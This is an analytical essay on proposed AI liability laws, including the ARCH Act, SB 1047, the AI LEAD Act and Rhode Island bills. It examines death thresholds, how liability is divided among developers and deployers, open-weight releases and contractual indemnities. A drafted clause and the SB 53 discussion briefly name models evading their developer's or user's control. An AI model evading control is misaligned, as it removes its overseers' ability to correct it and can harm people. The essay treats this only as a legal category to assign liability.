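In the first three, the threshold describes a risk that developers must plan for, so the exact figure matters little. A safety plan for accidents that might kill 50 people will look much like one for accidents that might kill 60. A second Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*, also sets its threshold at more than 100 people or $1 billion, and requires safety plans and audits.

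The final text of California's SB 1047 let the attorney general seek a penalty for a violation that injured one person, even if the harm fell below the bill's threshold. Under the ARCH Act, by contrast, strict liability depends on that act's own threshold, which a court applies after people have died, so one death can determine whether a hundred families have a claim.

SB 3444 would have the opposite effect at the same threshold. It would shield developers from liability only for "critical harms", which Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) defines as shown in the table, and which also include weapons development. A developer that had published its safety reports and been careless but not reckless could therefore owe damages for 99 deaths but nothing for 100.

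### What the hundredth death costs

Suppose courts award $10 million per death, and families have a 20% chance of proving negligence when an accident falls below the ARCH threshold. If an accident kills 99 people, the developer can expect to pay 20% of $990 million, or $198 million. If it kills 100, the developer owes the full $1 billion, which is $802 million more.

More generally, let d be the damages per death and p the chance of proving negligence. Expected liability for n deaths is

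p × d × n if n is below 100, and d × n if n is 100 or more.

If d is the damages per death and p is the chance that families could prove negligence, a developer's expected liability rises by 100d − 99pd when the death toll goes from 99 to the threshold of 100. With damages of $10 million per death and an 80% chance of proving negligence, the increase would be $208 million. The threshold matters most when negligence is hardest to prove, and advocates say strict liability is most needed in those cases.

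An accident that would kill 40 people and has a 1% chance of happening costs the public $4 million in expectation. A $1 million safeguard that halves the chance is worth $2 million to the public. But if no court would know to ask about the safeguard, it saves the developer only $400,000, so the developer won't buy it. For an accident that would kill 400, halving the same 1% chance saves both the public and the developer $20 million, provided the developer can pay. The Act therefore gives developers a reason to shift safety spending towards preventing the largest accidents, as its drafters presumably want, but it does little to prevent smaller ones.

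Containment means limiting the damage once an accident has begun, for example by shutting a model down or warning hospitals. The threshold distorts incentives for containment more sharply. Holding the death toll to 99 instead of 110 saves 11 lives, worth $110 million at the assumed rate, but cuts the developer's expected liability by $902 million. Reducing the toll further, from 99 to 50, saves another 49 lives, worth $490 million, but cuts expected liability by only $98 million. A developer that was sure the toll would stay below 100 would therefore have much less reason to contain the accident quickly.

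The effect is weaker before an accident, because nobody knows how many people it will kill. If any toll from 50 to 149 is equally likely, the average harm is $995 million and the developer's average liability is about $697 million. The developer therefore bears 70% of the harm on average, with no sudden jump in liability to plan around. The jump matters again in court, where a developer facing exactly 100 alleged deaths would owe $802 million less if it showed that one of them was an unrelated heart attack.

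### The first plaintiff's problem

Suppose several hundred hospitals use a frontier model to check medication orders, and it begins approving a dangerous combination of drugs. A widow learns of 30 deaths, including her husband's, and sues. Nobody yet knows whether the total will reach 100.

The Act doesn't specify who must prove the total. Claimants ordinarily must prove every element of a claim, so the widow would have to show that the model caused at least 99 deaths besides her husband's. She has no automatic right to the other patients' medical records. The developer may have reported the deaths to the state under SB 53, but that law exempts incident reports from public records requests. California will publish yearly totals from 2027, with the details anonymised. She could ask the court to order the developer to hand over its records, but those may not show which patients died.

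The jury also needs to know how to count deaths toward the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 100 deaths, and the evidence shows 120 suspected deaths, each 80% likely to have been caused by the model. If jurors consider the deaths one at a time, they will count all 120, because the model more likely than not caused each one. But the expected total is only 96, and if the deaths are independent, the chance that the model caused 100 or more is about one in five.

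The two methods can also differ in the other direction. If there are 300 suspected deaths, each 40% likely to have been caused by the model, a jury that considers each death separately would count none, even though the true total is about 99% likely to be at least 100. The threshold concerns the total, so the Act should let claimants prove the total with statistics about the whole group. Each family would still have to prove the cause of its own loss.

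Section 7(a) allows class actions, which could settle the total for everyone in one trial. Courts often refuse to try wrongful death claims as a class because the facts differ from victim to victim, but some might do so to decide only the total. The drafters should also correct the section's description of who can sue, "any person suffering catastrophic harm", because a harm of 100 deaths is spread across many people. A court would probably read the phrase to include anyone who suffered part of the harm.

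### Waiting and settling

The Act doesn't specify whether courts should pause a claim while the death toll is still rising. If the widow goes to trial when she can prove only 80 deaths, she loses the strict liability claim and normally can't bring it again when the toll reaches 100. If she waits to sue, she has six years under the Act but, in many states, only two or three to bring a negligence claim. Her safest course is to file both claims and ask the judge to pause the strict liability claim, which could leave her without compensation for years.

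Separate trials could also produce different totals. If the first jury finds 97 deaths, that finding doesn't bind other families, because they weren't parties to the case. If it finds 103, many courts could hold the developer to that number in later cases. The developer therefore has a strong incentive to settle with the first plaintiff before any jury counts the deaths.

Early settlements favour the side that knows the likely death toll. Under the earlier figures, a death claim is worth $2 million if the toll stays below 100 and $10 million if it reaches 100. A family that thinks the two outcomes equally likely should not accept less than $6 million. But a family that knows of only 30 deaths may accept $2 million when the developer expects 150 based on its logs.

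People who sign a standard settlement give up all further claims, so that family would probably get nothing more. The family could argue that a settlement is a contract, and that under section 7(c)(1) the Act's remedies override any contrary provision in a contract. A court would more likely limit that clause to terms people accept before an injury, because otherwise families could settle and then sue again, and developers would stop settling early.

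The drafters could address both problems with a clause such as:

> If a claimant proves that a model caused the claimant's loss and presents credible evidence that the same cause killed 50 or more people, the court shall presume that the harm is catastrophic unless the developer proves otherwise. If a developer settles a claim and the harm later proves catastrophic, the developer shall pay the claimant any remaining damages due under this Act.

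The first sentence puts the burden on the party that has the logs, but it also creates a smaller abrupt change at 50 deaths. The second sentence protects families who need money quickly, but it gives developers less reason to settle early.

Another option is to have a public official decide whether a catastrophe has occurred. Similarly, under American nuclear law, an operator loses certain defences, including that it wasn't at fault, if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". A single decision avoids conflicting verdicts, but it can also exclude every victim at once. In 1980 the Commission decided that the Three Mile Island accident didn't qualify.

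### Adding up a year's deaths

The twelve-month rule prevents a developer from escaping liability just because the deaths its model caused were spread out over time. The medication deaths, for example, might occur one by one in different hospitals, and SB 53's "single incident" wording might not cover them.

But the ARCH Act doesn't require the deaths to have anything in common except the developer. Suppose a company's models have 500 million users and contribute to one death per 5 million users a year, through bad medical advice, driving errors and accidents with machinery. That makes 100 deaths, which count as a catastrophe under the Act. A competitor's equally dangerous models, with 50 million users, contribute to 10 deaths, which don't. For the largest developers, the Act could become a rule of strict liability for everyday fatal accidents, which is much closer to Rhode Island's approach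 than the Act's drafters suggest. It would be stricter than Rhode Island's approach, because victims wouldn't have to show that the model did anything that would be wrongful if a person did it.

Because the Act counts deaths in "any" twelve-month period, claimants can choose the start date. If a company's models cause 60 deaths between July and December 2027 and 50 more by the end of June 2028, the total is 110, even if neither calendar year reaches 100. The Act also doesn't limit the count to deaths in the state that enacts it, so a court in Providence might have to decide what caused a death in Mumbai.

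A company with 90 deaths already counted against it would have an unusually strong reason to restrict its models until the oldest deaths dropped out of the counting period. The restrictions might save lives, but the incentive would disappear once those deaths no longer counted, even if the models were no safer.

The count includes deaths from any of the developer's "AI models", but section 5(b) imposes liability only for harm from a "frontier AI model". A death caused by a developer's small model could therefore help other families reach the threshold of 100 deaths without giving the victim's own family a claim.

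A better rule would add up deaths from "the same or substantially similar conduct by one or more models". That would cover a dosing error repeated in 300 hospitals, but not a year of unrelated accidents. Lawyers would argue over what counts as similar, though courts already face this kind of question when they decide whether to try defective product cases together.

### Disruption without a number

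The infrastructure test may be the easiest for a victim to meet. It covers critical infrastructure as federal law defines it (systems and assets vital to the country) and anything else whose disruption would have a "debilitating impact" on the state. The disruption only has to be "significant".

Suppose a model that controls a city's water supply makes an error that cuts off water to 40,000 homes for six hours. Nobody is hurt, and businesses lose $3 million. The water system is plainly vital, so the dispute would be over whether a six-hour outage is significant. If a court decided it was, the developer would be strictly liable for the outage, even though it would not be strictly liable for an error elsewhere that killed 99 people.

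The widow in the hospital example would therefore be wise to plead disruption of the health system before trying to prove 100 deaths. The attorney general would also have a reason to use this test, because the Act's $5 million limit on civil penalties doesn't apply in infrastructure cases. SB 1047 was more careful, since its provision on cyberattacks against infrastructure required mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. A drafter who didn't want to require that much damage could measure the disruption directly, for example as the loss of an essential service to 100,000 people for 24 hours.

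The state part of the test also probably contains an editing error. It covers the disruption of any "model or asset", where the federal definition has "systems and assets". Someone may have replaced "system" with "model" throughout the bill. Under a literal reading, an outage of a popular AI model could itself be a catastrophe if enough of the state's economy depended on it.

### A way around the threshold

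Section 5(a) may undo the threshold for many victims. It declares frontier AI development an abnormally dangerous activity "within the meaning of the common law", with no condition about severity. The common law rule for such activities applies even if only one person dies, and section 8 preserves common law claims. A single victim's family could therefore skip section 5(b) and sue under the common law, relying on the legislature's declaration.

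The drafters evidently didn't intend this. The Future of Life Institute's summary of the bill describes the activity as ultra-hazardous "only when a frontier AI model causes catastrophic harm", but those words aren't in the bill. Adding "for the purposes of this Act only" to section 5(a) would prevent this. A legislature that wanted to help victims of smaller accidents could leave the section as it is, but it should do so deliberately.

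### Is a threshold worth having?

The main argument for a threshold is that it limits strict liability to the kind of harm that is distinctive to frontier AI. The Future of Life Institute's summary emphasises failures on a scale that "no victim, deployer, or insurer can absorb". Existing law has long dealt with cases similar to a chatbot giving one person bad advice about a ladder. A threshold also keeps an untested rule out of thousands of small disputes.

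However, strict liability works best on harms that a developer can pay for in full. For a developer with $2 billion to lose, that means harms of up to $2 billion. If each death is valued at $10 million, the ARCH Act's death test covers only harms of $1 billion or more, so it leaves out half of that range. It also gives up the chance to act on smaller accidents that warn of larger ones.

The threshold also treats equally bereaved families differently. A woman whose husband is the only person killed by a model's error has the same loss, and the same difficulty finding out what happened inside the developer's laboratory, as a woman whose husband is one of 100 people killed. The Future of Life Institute (2026), in its summary of the companion product liability bill, uses a child's suicide as an example of harm that depends on developers' choices. That bill would help the child's family only if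 they could show that the model was defective.

Supporters can also argue that a narrow bill is easier to pass, but there is little evidence that the ARCH Act's threshold would win votes. The act is not known to have been introduced in any state. Rhode Island's bills had no threshold and failed twice, against opposition from business groups. But the Rhode Island Business Coalition's main objection, that developers can't see or control how others use their models, applies to large accidents too. SB 1047 had a high threshold and was still vetoed. SB 53 and the RAISE Act became law, but neither makes developers compensate victims.

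### Other places to draw the line

A legislature could lower the threshold to 10 deaths. It could instead use a sliding scale, making the developer strictly liable for a share of the damages that rises by 1 percentage point with each death, up to 100%. Plaintiffs could still recover the rest by proving negligence. Or the legislature could drop the threshold and cover all physical harm. The table shows the developer's expected liability under each rule, again assuming $10 million per death and a 20% chance of proving negligence.

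| Rule | 9 deaths | 10 deaths | 99 deaths | 100 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH Act | $18 million | $20 million | $198 million | $1 billion |
| Threshold of 10 deaths | $18 million | $100 million | $990 million | $1 billion |
| Sliding scale | $24 million | $28 million | $982 million | $1 billion |
| All physical harm | $90 million | $100 million | $990 million | $1 billion |

The threshold of ten deaths cuts the largest jump in liability from one additional death from $802 million to $82 million, and ten deaths are far easier to prove than a hundred. The sliding scale removes the jump but makes proof harder, because every family's award would depend on the total number of deaths, and each new death would reopen the awards already made. The developer would also pay too much near the top of the scale, where the hundredth death would add about $18 million to its liability instead of $10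 million.

A statute that covers all physical harm needs no numerical threshold and fits the common law rule for blasting. It would leave out people who lose only money, such as the phishing victims in Weil's example, and bring in many everyday accidents. The Future of Life Institute (2024) tried to limit the rule by capability instead, keeping strict liability for the most advanced systems.

Weil would limit it by the kind of harm. He wants developers to pay when harm arises from the inherent danger of building systems with unpredictable capabilities and uncontrollable behaviour, even if the harm is limited. A statute could make this more concrete by borrowing SB 53's list of dangerous conduct without its figures:

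> A frontier developer is strictly liable for any death, bodily injury or damage to tangible property that its model causes by carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, by giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 already requires developers to report a single death from a loss of control to the state. Under this clause, the victim's family could also claim compensation, even if there were fewer than 100 victims. The widow in the hospital example couldn't, because approving the wrong drugs is not one of the listed acts. To cover her case too, a legislature would have to add dangerous errors in medical care to the list, or cover all physical harm.

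## How liability is divided among developers, deployers and open-weight releasers

One company may train a model, another fine-tune it, a third connect it to a hospital's records and a fourth rent out the servers it runs on. If the model causes an accident, the ARCH Act would hold only the frontier developers among them liable. The AI LEAD Act would sometimes extend liability to deployers, the people and firms that put a model to use. Under the Rhode Island bills, a user's or intermediary's fault can eliminate the developer's strict liability.

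### The chain of development

Section 5(c) of the Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act makes all the frontier developers in a model's "chain of development" jointly and severally liable, so victims can collect full damages from any one of them. The chain includes any frontier developer that trained the original model, did material fine-tuning or other work on its capabilities, or released the weights behind the harmful deployment. A developer that pays more than its share can recover the excess from the others through a contribution claim.

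Suppose a company with $20 billion licenses its model to a second frontier developer, which fine-tunes it to run chemical plants. The model causes an explosion that kills 150 people and does $6 billion in harm. The court attributes 30% of the harm to the original training and 70% to the fine-tuning. If both companies are solvent, the original developer ends up paying $1.8 billion and the fine-tuner $4.2 billion, whichever of them the victims sue. If the fine-tuner has only $500 million, the original developer pays $5.5 billion.

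If each company owed only its own share, the victims would collect $2.3 billion and bear the other $3.7 billion. Joint and several liability moves that $3.7 billion to the original developer, which, unlike the victims, chose the fine-tuner. If the chance of such an accident is 0.1% a year, the fine-tuner's lack of money adds $3.7 million to the original developer's expected annual costs. The developer can raise the licence fee by that amount, ask for proof that the fine-tuner can pay, or choose a richer customer. It also has a reason to check the fine-tuner's safety tests.

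The Act doesn't specify who covers an insolvent company's share when two solvent developers remain. If three companies' shares of $6 billion in damages are 30%, 50% and 20%, and the company with the 50% share has nothing, the developer with the 30% share might pay the victims the full amount and recover only $1.2 billion from the developer with the 20% share. Some states would instead divide the missing share in proportion to the solvent developers' shares, so the developer with the 20% share would owe $2.4 billion in total. A proposal in Lawfare would go further by making frontier companies jointly liable for catastrophic losses that one of them can't pay.

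When dividing damages, the court considers how much each developer's work on the model's capabilities caused the harm, how much the developer contributed to the deployment configuration, and how close its actions were to the harm in time and function. The court does not consider fault, which keeps arguments about reasonable care out of the case but weakens each developer's incentive to take precautions. If a $10 million safeguard would cut expected harm by $15 million, and two developers would each bear half the harm, the safeguard saves either one only $7.5 million, less than it costs. A licensor and its licensee can agree to split the cost, but a company that publishes a model probably won't reach such an agreement with a stranger who fine-tunes it. If each developer's share also depended on fault, one that skipped an obvious safeguard would expect to pay more than half.

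The definition excludes a developer from the chain only if its contribution was so remote that "no reasonable factfinder could conclude" it was a proximate cause, meaning a cause close enough to the harm for the law to hold someone responsible. If other companies have retrained a base model twice, reasonable juries could disagree about whether it was a proximate cause. Even if the jury in the case decides it was not, the definition, read literally, keeps the base model's developer in the chain. Victims could then collect all their damages from that developer, which would never get the money back if the others in the chain were bankrupt. The drafters should instead exclude any developer whose contribution "was not a proximate cause of the harm".

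The Rhode Island Business Coalition points out that many products contain several AI models from different teams. The ARCH Act's chain traces one model back through the models it was derived from, so it doesn't link two developers whose separate models fail together. A court would probably let the victims sue both, but the Act doesn't provide for it.

### Whom the ARCH Act exempts

Section 6 exempts everyone except the frontier developers in the chain. It lists deployers, integrators that build the model into other products, resellers, cloud providers, end users, suppliers of datasets and tools, and accredited universities. Some exemptions have conditions. For example, a reseller must pass the model on under substantially the same terms, and a cloud provider must not materially shape the model's design. But the list is "without limitation", so a reseller that rewrites the terms is probably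 still exempt under the general rule. A university that trains a frontier model is probably not exempt, because section 6(b) denies the exemption to anyone who is also a frontier developer in the chain.

The Act's findings justify these exemptions on the ground that deployers have limited ability to test or safeguard the underlying model. The exemptions reverse the usual treatment of dynamite, where the contractor who sets it off is strictly liable but the company that sold it usually isn't. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that courts typically decline to hold manufacturers strictly liable for dangerous objects that have left their control. There is good reason to treat AI differently, because a blasting contractor understands dynamite well, while a hospital knows far less about a model than the laboratory that trained it.

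However, deployers also make decisions that affect safety. *Responsibility follows control* points out that whoever builds a product on a model controls which data and tools it can reach, which actions need human approval and what the system logs.

Liability may do little to deter an exempt deployer from removing safeguards. Suppose an engineering firm with $50 million in assets removes a model's safeguards because its customers dislike refusals. The firm earns an extra $2 million, but the change adds a 0.5% chance of a $1.5 billion catastrophe, an expected cost to the public of $7.5 million. The firm owes nothing under the Act. Section 6(c) preserves other law, so victims could sue the firm for negligence, but they have little reason to if the developer can pay them in full without a dispute about fault. The developer might then seek contribution from the firm under the state's general law.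 Even if a catastrophe were certain to cost the firm everything it owned, its expected loss would be only $250,000, so it would still remove the safeguards.

The developer has a strong reason to stop the firm, but little power to do so if the firm has downloaded published weights. The developer also cannot make the firm promise to cover the developer's losses, because the Act voids such promises. The drafters could withdraw the exemption from any deployer that knowingly disables a safeguard. The firm would still have only $50 million to lose, so the developer should remain liable too.

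The institute's companion product liability bill, by Tsalidis, makes deployers and distributors jointly and severally liable with developers if a model is defective. A developer can avoid being treated as the manufacturer by proving that someone else substantially altered the model and that the alteration caused the harm. But an alteration doesn't count if the developer should have known that releasing the model would make the alteration possible. Developers know that people remove safeguards from published models, so this defence would rarely help them when someone does so.

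### When a deployer pays under the AI LEAD Act

Under section 102 of the US Senate's AI LEAD Act, a deployer is liable as a developer if it substantially modifies the product, or if it intentionally misuses the product and the misuse causes the harm. A deployer that only licenses or uses the product is not liable as a developer.

A substantial modification is a deliberate change that "was not authorized or reasonably anticipated by the developer" and that alters the product's purpose, function, design or use. This most naturally means that the developer must have neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated the change. A deployer that removes safeguards could therefore argue that its change doesn't count because everyone expects people to do this. Deleting "or reasonably anticipated" would let a developer make its customers liable for ordinary fine-tuning by forbidding it in the licence.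 It would be better to add the knowing removal of a safeguard as a separate ground.

A modification frees the developer from strict liability only if it "solely" caused the harm. If both parties contributed, section 302(c) makes each "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". The phrase contradicts itself, because joint and several liability means liability for the whole harm. If a developer caused 60% of a $10 million loss and a bankrupt deployer caused the rest, the victim might collect $6 million or $10 million, depending on which half of the phrase the court followed.

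The court may also hold a deployer liable to the same extent as the developer if the developer is insolvent, beyond the court's jurisdiction or otherwise unable to answer for the harm. If a solvent developer is a party to the case, the court must dismiss a deployer that asks to be dismissed and isn't liable under section 102. A deployer held liable in the developer's place can claim its losses and legal fees from the developer, but that claim is worth little if the developer is bankrupt.

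Making deployers liable when a developer can't be made to pay gives them a reason to choose suppliers that can. Suppose a hospital chain can use a free model from a small foreign laboratory or pay a large American developer $300,000 a year for another. Each model has a 1% annual chance of injuring patients through a defect, with damages of $50 million. If the foreign laboratory can't be made to pay, the free model exposes the hospital chain to $500,000 a year in expected damages, so the paid model is cheaper. The ARCH Act would not give the hospital chain this reason to choose the paid model, because it never makes a deployer liable in a developer's place.

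The AI LEAD Act also requires foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States to accept legal papers. This makes them easier to sue but doesn't give courts access to their money.

The stand-in rule is too broad because a "deployer" includes anyone who uses an AI system for "personal" purposes. Someone who runs a free model on a laptop could be liable for a bankrupt developer's mistake. The drafters should limit the rule to businesses.

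Dismissing deployers, such as hospitals, when the developer looks solvent may also fail when many people are hurt. A developer with $2 billion could pay any one of 500 judgments of $50 million, but not all of them. Courts might dismiss the hospitals early, and later victims might then find that the developer's money is gone. Any dismissal should let the victim bring the hospital back into the case if the developer can't pay.

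### Fault that ends the claim in Rhode Island

Under Rhode Island's H 8052 and its 2025 bill, H 5224, an intermediary's fault ends the entire strict liability claim against the developer, even if the model's own flaws caused most of the damage. Neither bill divides the loss between them.

What's Up Newp quotes Senator Victoria Gu describing the 2025 proposal as concerned with harm "that the user never intended". Her description explains why a claim should fail if the user intended the harm, but not why it should fail if the user was only slightly careless.

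*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) offers a better defence of the rule. In its example, a university negligently fine-tunes a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would or should hold the original developer strictly liable, because developers would then be reluctant to share models for useful work. This is convincing when the fine-tuning causes the whole error, but much less so when the original model also contributed to it. If the damages were divided, the developer would pay only for its own share of the error.

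TechNet, opposing H 5224, wrote that downstream negligence "should be attributed to other parties". Both Rhode Island bills are more favorable to developers than TechNet's position, because they also exempt the developer from strict liability for its own share.

H 8052 also treats a company that fine-tunes a model as both a developer and an intermediary. If it fine-tunes the model negligently, the victim loses the strict liability claim against that company too, and has to prove the negligence. If nobody was negligent, the original developer and the fine-tuner are both strictly liable, and the state's general rules determine how they divide the damages.

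A developer would have reason to write long operating manuals, log every departure from them, and sell through integrators, because each intermediary is another party whose negligence could defeat the claim against it. Deployers would have a strong reason to be careful, since one mistake could leave them as the only defendant.

To compare the texts, suppose a small integrator negligently changes a frontier model in a way the developer didn't anticipate. The change leads to an explosion that kills 150 people and costs $2 billion. The court attributes 80% of the harm to the developer and 20% to the integrator, which has no money.

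| Text | What victims must prove about the developer or model | What the developer pays | What it has reason to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH Act | The model caused the catastrophe | $2 billion | Vet customers and monitor use |
| AI LEAD Act, strict claim | The model was defective when sold or distributed | $1.6 billion or $2 billion | Fix defects and define intended uses narrowly |
| Future of Life Institute's product liability bill | The model was defective | Probably $2 billion | Test for foreseeable alterations |
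| H 8052 | The developer was negligent | Nothing under the strict claim | Collect evidence of others' negligence |

### Published weights

Under section 5(d) of the ARCH Act, a frontier developer that "releases model weights or other technical artifacts" is strictly liable for "all reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm" caused by any deployment of the model, or by any model derived from it, within five years of release.

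Section 5(d) probably limits liability for open-weight releases, although the Future of Life Institute's summary introduces it with the words "Open-weight releases carry responsibility", as if it extended liability. A developer that publishes weights is already in the chain of development, where the Act sets neither a foreseeability limit nor a five-year limit. Both limits in section 5(d) would be pointless if it only added to that general rule, so a court would probably read them as limiting the developer's liability for open models.

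The clause may still widen liability in one respect. The words "any deployment" seem to include deployment by a terrorist, while the developer of a closed model can argue more easily that the terrorist caused the deaths. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that AI companies' own warnings about misuse help to show that it was foreseeable. They add that courts sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because liability would seem unfair, so the foreseeability limit could still protect some developers. The limit also gives developers a reason not to look for dangers, as a negligence rule does.

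The limits oddly leave a company whose model is stolen with more liability than one that publishes its model. If a foreign spy steals weights that a company has guarded, the company hasn't released them, so the general rule applies and it is liable even for unforeseeable catastrophes, with no five-year cut-off. If the company had published the same weights, both limits would apply. In a statement to the US Senate, Mackenzie Arnold suggested considering strict liability for malicious use of both stolen and published weights, or else a duty to keep weights secure.

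The five-year limit is defensible if the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold each year. A model that costs $100 million to train today would then cost about $400,000 to match in five years, so an attacker would gain little from the old weights. But if progress is slower, or the attacker lacks training data or skilled staff, the old weights could remain valuable. Nobody can recall published weights after discovering a danger, whereas the developer of a closed model can switch it off. A legislature could keep the developer of an open-weight model liable after five years unless the developer proves that equally capable models are freely available from others.

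### The open-source objection and the reply

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* objects that proposals of this kind, including Rhode Island's, would discourage open development at the frontier. Open models let independent researchers study safety, let users keep their data private and reduce the power of a few large companies, but their developers collect little of that value. Ramakrishnan adds that a general-purpose model has so many possible uses that its developer can't easily foresee or insure against all of them. For similar reasons, he notes, courts have refused to hold manufacturers of sound components strictly liable when another company builds them into a defective product.

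Weil replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that governments should reward such benefits with grants, tax credits or prizes. Ramakrishnan doubts that this would work, because a general subsidy doesn't change what a developer gains from each feature. Suppose a model's ability to write a certain kind of security code brings the public $5 million in benefits and $1 million in expected harm, but earns the developer only $200,000. A strictly liable developer would remove that ability, even if it had received a $100 million grant. Only a subsidy for that particular ability would change its decision, and a government would struggle to price thousands of such subsidies.

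This objection is weaker against the ARCH Act than against a statute covering every injury, because developers would pay only for catastrophes. The objection is strongest for cybersecurity, where the same ability might help an attacker shut down a hospital and help thousands of hospitals protect themselves.

Some people in the industry want no liability for base models. Ramakrishnan cites the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who argues that only specific applications should create liability. Ramakrishnan calls that position indefensible. Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, compares special treatment for open-source AI to charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that shielded charities from lawsuits. He argues that giving something away may be generous but doesn't remove the reasons to require due care. This is a good argument against immunity, but due care is the negligence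 standard, so it doesn't show that open developers should be strictly liable.

The best argument for holding open-weight releasers strictly liable is that they cannot withdraw a model's weights after publishing them. They therefore have to find dangerous abilities, and test how easily strangers can remove the safeguards, before release. Strict liability matters most for precautions like these, which courts struggle to judge.

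A developer might give a model's weights to trusted researchers and hospitals first, and publish them only if nothing went wrong. The ARCH Act doesn't define "release", so its five-year liability period might start with that private transfer. A developer that waited two years to publish would then face only three years of liability to the public. Starting the period at publication would remove that advantage.

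## Bans on shifting liability by contract

Even if a statute makes a frontier developer pay the victims of an accident, the developer may be able to recover the money from its customers by contract. The ARCH Act's findings state that developers "routinely use business-to-business contracts to shield themselves from liability". That act, the AI LEAD Act and the final text of SB 1047 therefore all make some contract terms unenforceable.

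### What developers' contracts contain

Most business customers accept a developer's standard terms. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as of November 2026, Anthropic provides its models "as is" and doesn't promise that their answers are accurate. The customer has to decide whether an answer suits its purpose and whether a person should check it first. The terms cap each side's liability to the other at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months, even for negligence or strict product liability.

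That cap doesn't apply to indemnities, which are promises by one party to bear another's liability. If a third party sues Anthropic over a customer's inputs, or over use that breaks Anthropic's rules, the customer must defend the case and pay any judgment. Anthropic also indemnifies its customers, but only against intellectual property claims.

OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement has a similar disclaimer and cap, with an exception for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. Its customer indemnity is broader because it covers any claim related to an application the customer built on OpenAI's services, even if the customer followed every rule. The indemnity also covers "Customer Content". An earlier version of the agreement, the *Business Terms*, defined that phrase to include both customers' inputs and the model's outputs, but its indemnity covered only the inputs. If the definition hasn't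 changed, customers now also promise to pay for claims about the outputs.

ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a partly automated summary, indicates that the January 2026 version of the terms keeps the 12-month cap. Google's cloud contracts follow the same pattern, according to ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms*.

| Company | Most the customer can normally recover | Third-party claims the customer must pay for | Limit on the customer's indemnity |
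|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12 months of fees | Related to its inputs or to rule-breaking use | None |
| OpenAI (May 2025) | 12 months of fees | Related to its applications, its content or rule-breaking use | None |
| Google Cloud | 12 months of fees | Related to its data, its applications or rule-breaking use | None |

Suppose a hospital group pays OpenAI $2 million a year to use its model in a program that checks medication orders. The model approves a dangerous drug combination, 120 patients die, and their families win $1.2 billion from OpenAI under a strict liability statute. If the statute doesn't restrict contracts that shift liability, OpenAI can demand the whole $1.2 billion from the hospital group. If the group also lost $40 million itself, it could recover at most $2 million from OpenAI unless it proved that OpenAI was grossly negligent or worse.

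OpenAI offers US government buyers better terms. That version, approved in April 2026, has no customer indemnity, and its liability cap doesn't apply to deaths or injuries caused by OpenAI's negligence. Bargaining power explains only part of this, because federal law generally forbids agencies to promise open-ended indemnities. But the example shows that a developer will sell to customers who can't legally indemnify it.

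### Waivers, caps and indemnities

A waiver takes rights away from a victim who has accepted the developer's terms. For example, ChatGPT users agree to arbitration provisions in OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), so they may have to bring a claim before a private arbitrator instead of a jury. Under section 7(c)(1) of the Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act, the Act's remedies "supersede any contrary provision in a contract, terms of service, or user agreement", including provisions that require arbitration, limit liability or choose the court or governing law.

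The same clause overrides liability caps in contracts with business customers. Suppose a chemical company pays $3 million a year for a model that destroys $1.2 billion of its property. The contract would limit its recovery to $3 million, but under the Act it could claim the full loss. If the damage came to $900 million and nobody was hurt, the harm would probably not count as catastrophic, and the cap would apply to any other claim.

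Under an indemnity, victims can still collect from the developer, but the deployer must then reimburse it. Banning waivers alone would not prevent this. For instance, California Legislature's *California § 22948.33* (2025), on connected devices, voids any waiver of its chapter, but a customer that promises to pay a developer's debts hasn't waived any right of its own. Section 7(c)(2) of the ARCH Act therefore voids any term "requiring a person other than a frontier AI developer" to "indemnify, defend, or hold harmless" such a developer "for liability under this Act".

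The final text of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* voided contract terms that sought to "waive, preclude, or burden the enforcement" of liability for violating the bill, or to shift that liability to someone "in exchange for their use or access of" the developer's products. The June 2024 draft had no such clause.

Section 201 of the US Senate's AI LEAD Act forbids a developer's contract with a deployer from including language that "waives any right, proscribes any forum or procedure, or unreasonably limits liability". A similar rule covers terms and conditions. The bill doesn't mention indemnities from customers. A deployer could argue that an indemnity limits the developer's liability in practice, but the developer would answer that it still owes the victim full damages. The developer has the better argument on the wording, so a statute meant to ban indemnities should do so explicitly.

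Section 201 does have one advantage, because section 301 allows lawsuits over the forbidden language itself. Under the ARCH Act, a void indemnity is merely unenforceable, so a developer could leave it in the contract and hope that a customer who hadn't read the Act would pay.

### How a settlement could avoid the ARCH ban

A ban on indemnities "for liability under this Act" leaves indemnities for other claims intact. After a catastrophe, victims' families would probably sue for negligence as well as strict liability. If the developer settled both claims for $1 billion, the settlement could attribute $900 million to negligence, and the developer could then demand that sum from the deployer under an indemnity. The families would have little reason to object, because they would receive the same amount either way.

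The drafters could prevent this by replacing those words with "for liability arising from catastrophic harm, whether under this Act or any other law". A developer might still sue a customer for breaking a safety condition and claim the families' damages as its loss. The clause should therefore also void terms with the same effect as an indemnity.

### The accidental ban on insurance

A liability insurance policy is a contract that requires an insurer to indemnify and usually defend the policyholder. Because an insurer is "a person other than a frontier AI developer", the ARCH Act, read literally, voids a developer's insurance for liability under the Act. An insurer facing a $500 million claim would have a strong incentive to argue this.

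A court would probably resist reading a ban on shifting liability as voiding a developer's insurance, because that would leave victims with less money under a statute meant to compensate them. But even modest legal doubt could make insurance more expensive. SB 1047's wording avoids the problem because it bans shifting liability in exchange for access to a model, and insurers take on liability in exchange for premiums.

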